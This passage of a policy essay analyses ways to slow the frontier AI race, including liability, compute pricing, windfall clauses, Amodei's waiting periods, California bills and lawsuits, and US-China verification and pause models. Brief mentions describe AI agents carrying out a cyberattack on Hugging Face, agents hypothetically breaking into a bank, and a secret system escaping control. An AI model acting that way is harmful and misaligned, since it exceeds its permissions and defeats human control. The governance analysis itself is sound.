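Liability works much less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society an expected $50 billion. But a developer with $1 trillion in assets saves only $5 billion, because it can't lose more than $1 trillion, so it skips the precaution.

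Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk in advance, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, but it is better evidence that private insurance alone won't work.

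In the American nuclear industry, each reactor owner buys private insurance, and after a large accident all the owners must contribute to a shared fund. One owner's carelessness can therefore cost the others money, which gives them a reason to watch one another. A similar fund for AI would make each developer pay for part of the harm its rivals cause. Nuclear liability is capped, though, so the public bears any losses above the cap.

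The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for near misses, based on the larger disaster that could have happened. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case he has in mind. A developer would then pay for catastrophic risk before a disaster could bankrupt it. However, a jury would have to estimate a risk that experts dispute.

### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Governments can also pay for safety work, but this may not increase the total amount done. If a developer already spends $1 billion a year on safety and receives a $400 million grant, it can cut its own safety spending to $600 million and spend the other $400 million on capability research. Governments can avoid this by matching only new spending or by paying independent researchers instead. Even then, better safety research can lead racing developers to speed up, as it does in Gan's model.

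Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a blunter tool, the price of computing power. Developers in their model buy it and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends *x* units on performance and *y* on safety, then

*p* = *Bx*^β and *s* = *Ay*^α / *p*^θ,

where *p* is performance and *s* is a safety score. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β show how well each kind of work scales with computing power, and θ shows how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. The developer avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

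Multiplying both kinds of spending by *c* multiplies the safety score by *c*^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer that is 90% likely to avoid a disaster quadruples its spending on both. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 92.7%. If θ is 1.5, that chance falls to 86.4%, because the stronger system adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

Between identical competitors, cheaper computing power raises the risk whenever θ is greater than α/β. Developers in the model can change the split between performance and safety, and Jensen and colleagues found the same cutoff when they used a computer to solve for each developer's best choice. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. bill, would stop construction of new data centres and probably make computing power more expensive. In this model, that lowers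 the risk only if θ is above the cutoff, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

A small discount for a single developer can increase the danger by making the race more intense. A very large one makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can win while being careful. That result assumes that the prize is fixed and that the developer gains nothing from winning sooner. A discount that large would also concentrate power in one company.

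Giving the discount to the more careful developer is often not the safer choice, because its rival may respond by reducing its own safety efforts by more than the careful developer can make up for. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the developer that takes safety more seriously is reliably better only when the other thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. They checked these claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them. They suggest that future work study discounts tied to a promised level of safety, which would avoid accidentally subsidizing speed.

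### Sharing the winnings

A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. The threshold might be 1% of the world's economic output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year, which is several times the largest annual profit any company has made.

The clause is mainly a way to share the benefits of AI, but it also makes winning less valuable. If each developer in the 80% case of the worked example gave the public three quarters of whatever it took beyond half the prize, a lone fast developer would keep 57.5% instead of 80%. Its expected payoff would be 46 points, less than the 47.5 it would get by being careful alongside a careful rival, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

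Its effect stops there because the loser is no better off. A careful developer facing a fast rival still expects 16 points, so it does better by going fast too. If the same money went to the loser, the careful developer would expect 34 points, close to the 37.5 it could get by going fast. Paying the loser therefore does more to reduce racing, but it also looks more like a cartel.

Because the clause is a voluntary promise, it would be weakest once a company earned the profits it covers. Signing costs little today because those profits are unlikely. A company making trillions could move the money to a subsidiary, reinvest it so that little counts as profit, or fight the clause in court with more money than most governments have. Rivals that hadn't signed would also find it easier to attract investors.

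OpenAI has already abandoned a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring, when very large profits had begun to look possible, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter instead. A tax on extreme profits would be harder to escape. Neither a tax nor a clause would do much to deter executives or governments that want to be first for the power it brings.

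### Limits on speed

In November 2026 Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI. Three would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The testing rule could also slow development, because it would let a government agency block a training run as well as a release, according to Parekh.

The other two principles are about speed. The more unusual one would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next model, which would slow recursive self-improvement. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Safety researchers would get the new model before capability researchers, although work that makes a model follow instructions better could count as either safety or capability research.

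A waiting period slows developers more as AI research speeds up. Suppose the previous model does research half as fast as the new one and keeps working during the wait. With these made-up numbers, the time needed to build the next generation is:

| Without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 127 days | 157.5 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 60 days |

A 75-day wait adds 31% to the development time of a four-month model generation but doubles that of a one-month generation. The rule has little effect on the pace of development while progress is slow, but would slow it substantially if AI began to improve itself rapidly. A developer could weaken the rule by making many small upgrades, none large enough for the new model to count as significantly more capable.

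Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If reaching a critical level takes six more generations, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, since older models keep working during each wait.

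Amodei's last principle would block training or release when a model reaches a set level of ability without matching gains in safety and security. He had also considered capping the computing power used for capability research. A cap would probably be easier to check, but he now prefers ability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer.

California may test both approaches. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for research. State officials could tighten or loosen the limits. Gan's model suggests that a safety minimum alone would not stop the race, but SB 27 would also limit research.

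The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison. A ban stops law-abiding companies from profiting from superintelligence, but it makes building it in secret more valuable, which is one reason for such harsh penalties.

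*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is weakest in how it defines superintelligence. One definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models already beat most people at mathematics, programming and written exams, so a court could decide that products on sale today are illegal. The other definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to the danger Sanders and Casar describe but harder to test for.

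### Asking a court for a freeze

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are trying to stop the race without a new law. On November 12 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing anything more capable than their best systems on that date and from letting AI conduct or direct research into stronger systems by itself, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

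The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. Much of their evidence is the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they have had to divert money and staff to deal with the threat. They can sue only if they have suffered a loss of that kind. No ruling had been reported by mid-November.

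A court order would bind five rival developers at once, which no company can do alone, and they would not be conspiring by obeying it. But a judge has no staff to measure whether a model is more capable, and a freeze would also block a successor that was both stronger and safer. Four of the five developers are also defendants in *Buist*, where subscribers accuse them of agreeing to go too slowly.

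Florida has asked for something narrower, an order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after that request. The company had other reasons to pause after the Hugging Face attack, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with the decision.

### Rules that arrive late

Amodei used to worry about writing rules too early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead.

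Fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can build the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and SB 53 will not cover it. The usual remedy is to let an agency update the thresholds, but SB 53 requires only annual recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

Legislatures are slow too. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. If SB 27 passes in 2027 without that vote, its limits would start in 2028. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If he is right, only an emergency law, a court order or the companies could impose limits in time.

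Congress might also override the states. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but any bill still needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

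### Protecting the leaders

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, can produce rules that keep out newcomers. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. But SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties, and anyone training a frontier model already spends far more than $20 million on chips.

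A power to block training runs is more worrying, because an agency with close ties to the leading companies could use it against their challengers. Amodei asks for a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A limit that lets every developer improve by the same amount each year also keeps today's leader in front, whereas a ceiling on ability lets the others catch up.

Capture can also make rules too weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. Anthropic's support for a rule therefore doesn't reliably show that the rule is good. A better test is whether the rule would stop Anthropic from doing something it wants to do. A 90-day wait would meet that test, but a duty to publish a framework Anthropic already has would not.

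### Moving elsewhere

Developers could easily escape California's limits by moving their research if the limits applied only to work done in the state, since much of the largest computing equipment is already elsewhere. California could instead ban the sale of models whose developers hadn't followed its rules, wherever they did the work. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if farmers raised them in other states. AI companies would probably argue that limits on research burden the rest of the country much more than the pork rule did.

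Leaving the United States would be harder. A frontier developer would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and chips whose export the US government controls, and it would still want American customers. Companies could move some training to friendly countries over several years, so a short limit is less likely to cause this than a permanent one. An American speed limit would also benefit foreign developers, including Chinese companies, because American law can't make them slow down.

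## Agreements between states

Rival countries would need an agreement to slow down together. The United States and China don't have one, but by December 2026 they had set up a dialogue on AI risks and promised to warn each other about serious incidents.

### What an agreement has to settle

To limit a race, two governments have to agree on which activity to restrict, how to measure it, how to inspect each other, and what each may do after a breach. An agreement to "slow down AI" would leave all of these undecided. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations specifies the activity and the measure, but without inspections a state could break it in secret. Without an agreed response, the other state might ignore a serious breach or abandon the whole agreement over a clerical error.

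The United States and China are still working out basic terms for discussing AI. Before their talks in September 2026, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected them to start by defining terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

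### From narrow bans to a speed limit

Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Neither side gains if terrorists get that kind of help, and each could test the other's public models with the same set of dangerous requests. Open-weight models are the main difficulty because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. An effective ban might have to stop Chinese developers from releasing some of their best models.

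An agreement that is easy to reach can also be easy to break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret weapons programme.

Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. Either country could often catch a false result by repeating the tests once a model was public, but neither has to release its military models. A government that let foreigners measure how well its best model hacks would also reveal an intelligence secret.

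A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the hardest agreement of all. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is plausible if both countries slow down, but a limit on only one can backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing developers to a leading country and a follower. One of its rules, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, requires researchers to work with an AI model from some months earlier. If only the leader obeys, the danger from its own systems falls from 75% to 68%, but the total danger from both countries rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets a reckless follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

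### The missile limits of the 1970s

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The first came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972. For five years, neither country could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, which could reach its cap only by dismantling older launchers.

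The negotiators counted launchers because they couldn't count missiles. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but a silo is a concrete shaft that takes many months to build, and satellites can see the work. Neither country let in inspectors, so each relied on its own satellites and radar. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and radar or deliberately hide what the other was counting.

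A joint commission met in private to deal with doubts about compliance. In 1973 the Americans asked about unfamiliar new silos. The Soviets said they were for launch control, and later evidence supported this. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It agreed not to start sea trials of new missile submarines until it had finished, which it did within months. The agreement survived because the two sides could discuss a breach in private and settle on a proportionate remedy.

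The 1972 agreement left a large gap, though, because it didn't limit warheads, and engineers had learned to fit several separately aimed warheads on one missile. By putting three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, the United States could aim 1,650 warheads without building more silos. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, narrowed the gap with a rule that once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments kept to its main limits for several years.

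Better algorithms would open a similar gap in an AI agreement, since they let the same chips train a stronger model. AI is also harder to count than missiles because chips, unlike silos, have several uses, and a model can be copied in minutes without a factory. Training runs are harder for rivals to track than missile test flights because they give off little except heat.

The missile limits also did not have to control the speed of development. An inspector who missed a silo one year could find it the next, but a few months of undetected recursive self-improvement might decide the AI race.

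### Ways to check on a rival

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sets out ten methods (2024) and gives an example of how a state might evade each one. The main possibilities are:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power estimates | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Researchers use it, with wide margins of error |
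| Chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | Unregistered chips | Makers have sales records, but no international register exists |
| Inspections | Hidden chips or banned training at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Routine for nuclear material, untried between states for AI |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | A chip's location, and perhaps large training runs | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Location software exists; reports on training are still research |
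| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including work on algorithms | Small loyal teams, and work that AI agents do | Depends on legal protection, which is weak in China |

Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of the Horinger data centre from satellite images, and the top of their range was about four times the bottom. That is precise enough to find a giant data centre but not to prove that one is 20% over a limit. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them use more electricity than 100,000 American homes, while the electricity use of 1,000 could be mistaken for that of an ordinary factory.

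Electricity use also gives a hint of what the chips are doing. Chips serving customers draw more or less power as demand changes over the day, while training draws power more steadily. An operator who wanted to cheat could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

A register of chips would be more precise. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record serial numbers there and later ask to see particular chips. If a state had moved 5% of its registered chips to a secret site, a random sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time. Inspectors would still miss smuggled chips and any made in a secret factory, because those would not be in the register.

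Chips can also provide evidence of their location and use. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025. To check training as well, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors its training records, and they would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched.

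Neither government would readily trust reporting software that the other country had written. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. The two countries would probably have to design the software together.

Inspectors who can check a training run may also be able to steal from it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. The choice of staff affects both the risk of spying and whether governments accept the agreement, but each country still needs enough access to be confident that the others are complying without relying on their word.

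Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites and chips cannot, such as a secret research programme. But an engineer who reports on a Chinese state project risks a long prison sentence, and the rival government would still have to tell an honest warning from a planted one.

### Computing power or algorithms?

Computing power is easier to limit than algorithms because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. An algorithm may be a few pages of text, and a researcher can carry the main idea across a border in their head. Deciding which research to ban is also hard, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* takes no position on where the boundary should be.

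Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simple deal with China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Satellites could check this fairly well, and recursive self-improvement probably needs a lot more computing power. But if each year new chips did 40% more work per watt and training methods became three times as efficient, a state that kept replacing its chips could do nearly 18 times as much effective training after two years with the same electricity.

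A lasting limit on computing power therefore has to tighten over time or come with limits on research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting both the scale of training and dangerous research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The banned research could include work that threatens verification, such as a method for training large models on many small, scattered clusters, because this would make satellite images much less useful.

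### How long could a pause last?

A pause can become easier to cheat on even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a share *δ* of the rest. A gap of *G* then lasts ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

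During a joint pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader therefore has less time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

Gan calculates how much inspection would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If inspectors would uncover a breach at a rate of *m* per month and the victim has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Keeping the chance at 32% takes more inspection as *w* shrinks. With Gan's numbers, inspection costs more than the countries gain by not racing once *w* falls below 6.9 months.

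| Terms of a three-year pause | Last month in which it still pays both countries |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Responding to a breach takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan compares this with a plan from the AI Futures Project for a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is far longer than any period in the table, so such a pause would need cheap inspections, or limits on both new chips and research.

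The dates depend on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first matters, this kind of cheating gains nothing. With a 32% chance of detection, a state that cheats anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, which is dangerous if its secret system could escape control.

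A two-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, and the other country continues with its weaker precautions, the risk is still 79%. The two countries would therefore also need to agree on what happens after the pause.

### Export controls

American controls on chip exports lengthen the United States' lead, which it could use to work on safety. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lets the leader pause alone for 13.4 months instead of 12 without losing first place, while halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader allows 15.2 months. Better protection of models and research secrets might therefore give the leader more time than tighter chip controls, though Gan doesn't compare their costs.

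Copying already causes friction between the United States and China. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, and China rejected the charge, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Chip controls can help an agreement last, because a rival with fewer chips needs longer to catch up by cheating. But they may also give that rival less reason to sign. In Gan's main example, each country expects to win half of the strategic control at stake in an open race. If the leader expects 60% instead, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 2.9 months, because the follower gains less from restraint and is more tempted to cheat. A freeze at today's levels would also lock in the large American advantage in computing power. In 1972, by contrast, the Soviet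 Union got higher launcher limits to help offset better American technology.

The controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that Americans can't easily monitor. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that it may buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips but were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still work for now, but each year of progress by Chinese chipmakers would make a complete chip register harder to compile.

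Washington tightened the controls again three days before Trump and Xi met in November, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A government that wanted a speed limit could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. Bessent instead called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Officials who believe that have little reason to accept a limit.

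### What the two countries have agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. In a fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting SI incidents. China's list of outcomes, summarised in Wang's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same two items but uses the term AI. The two countries' militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

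The incident channel works like a hotline and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If American AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But the American government would first have to know about the attack, and OpenAI missed early signals of the Hugging Face attack.

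Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House has not defined "incident". Without a definition, officials under pressure can decide that an embarrassing accident doesn't count. By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the US-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

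Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't easily check either promise, because they can't see whether an officer weighed an AI system's advice or just approved it.

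*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that it must not "drift toward global governance". The planned exchange of testing methods could still help make Amodei's second kind of agreement possible, since two governments can't require the same tests until each knows how the other's tests work. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
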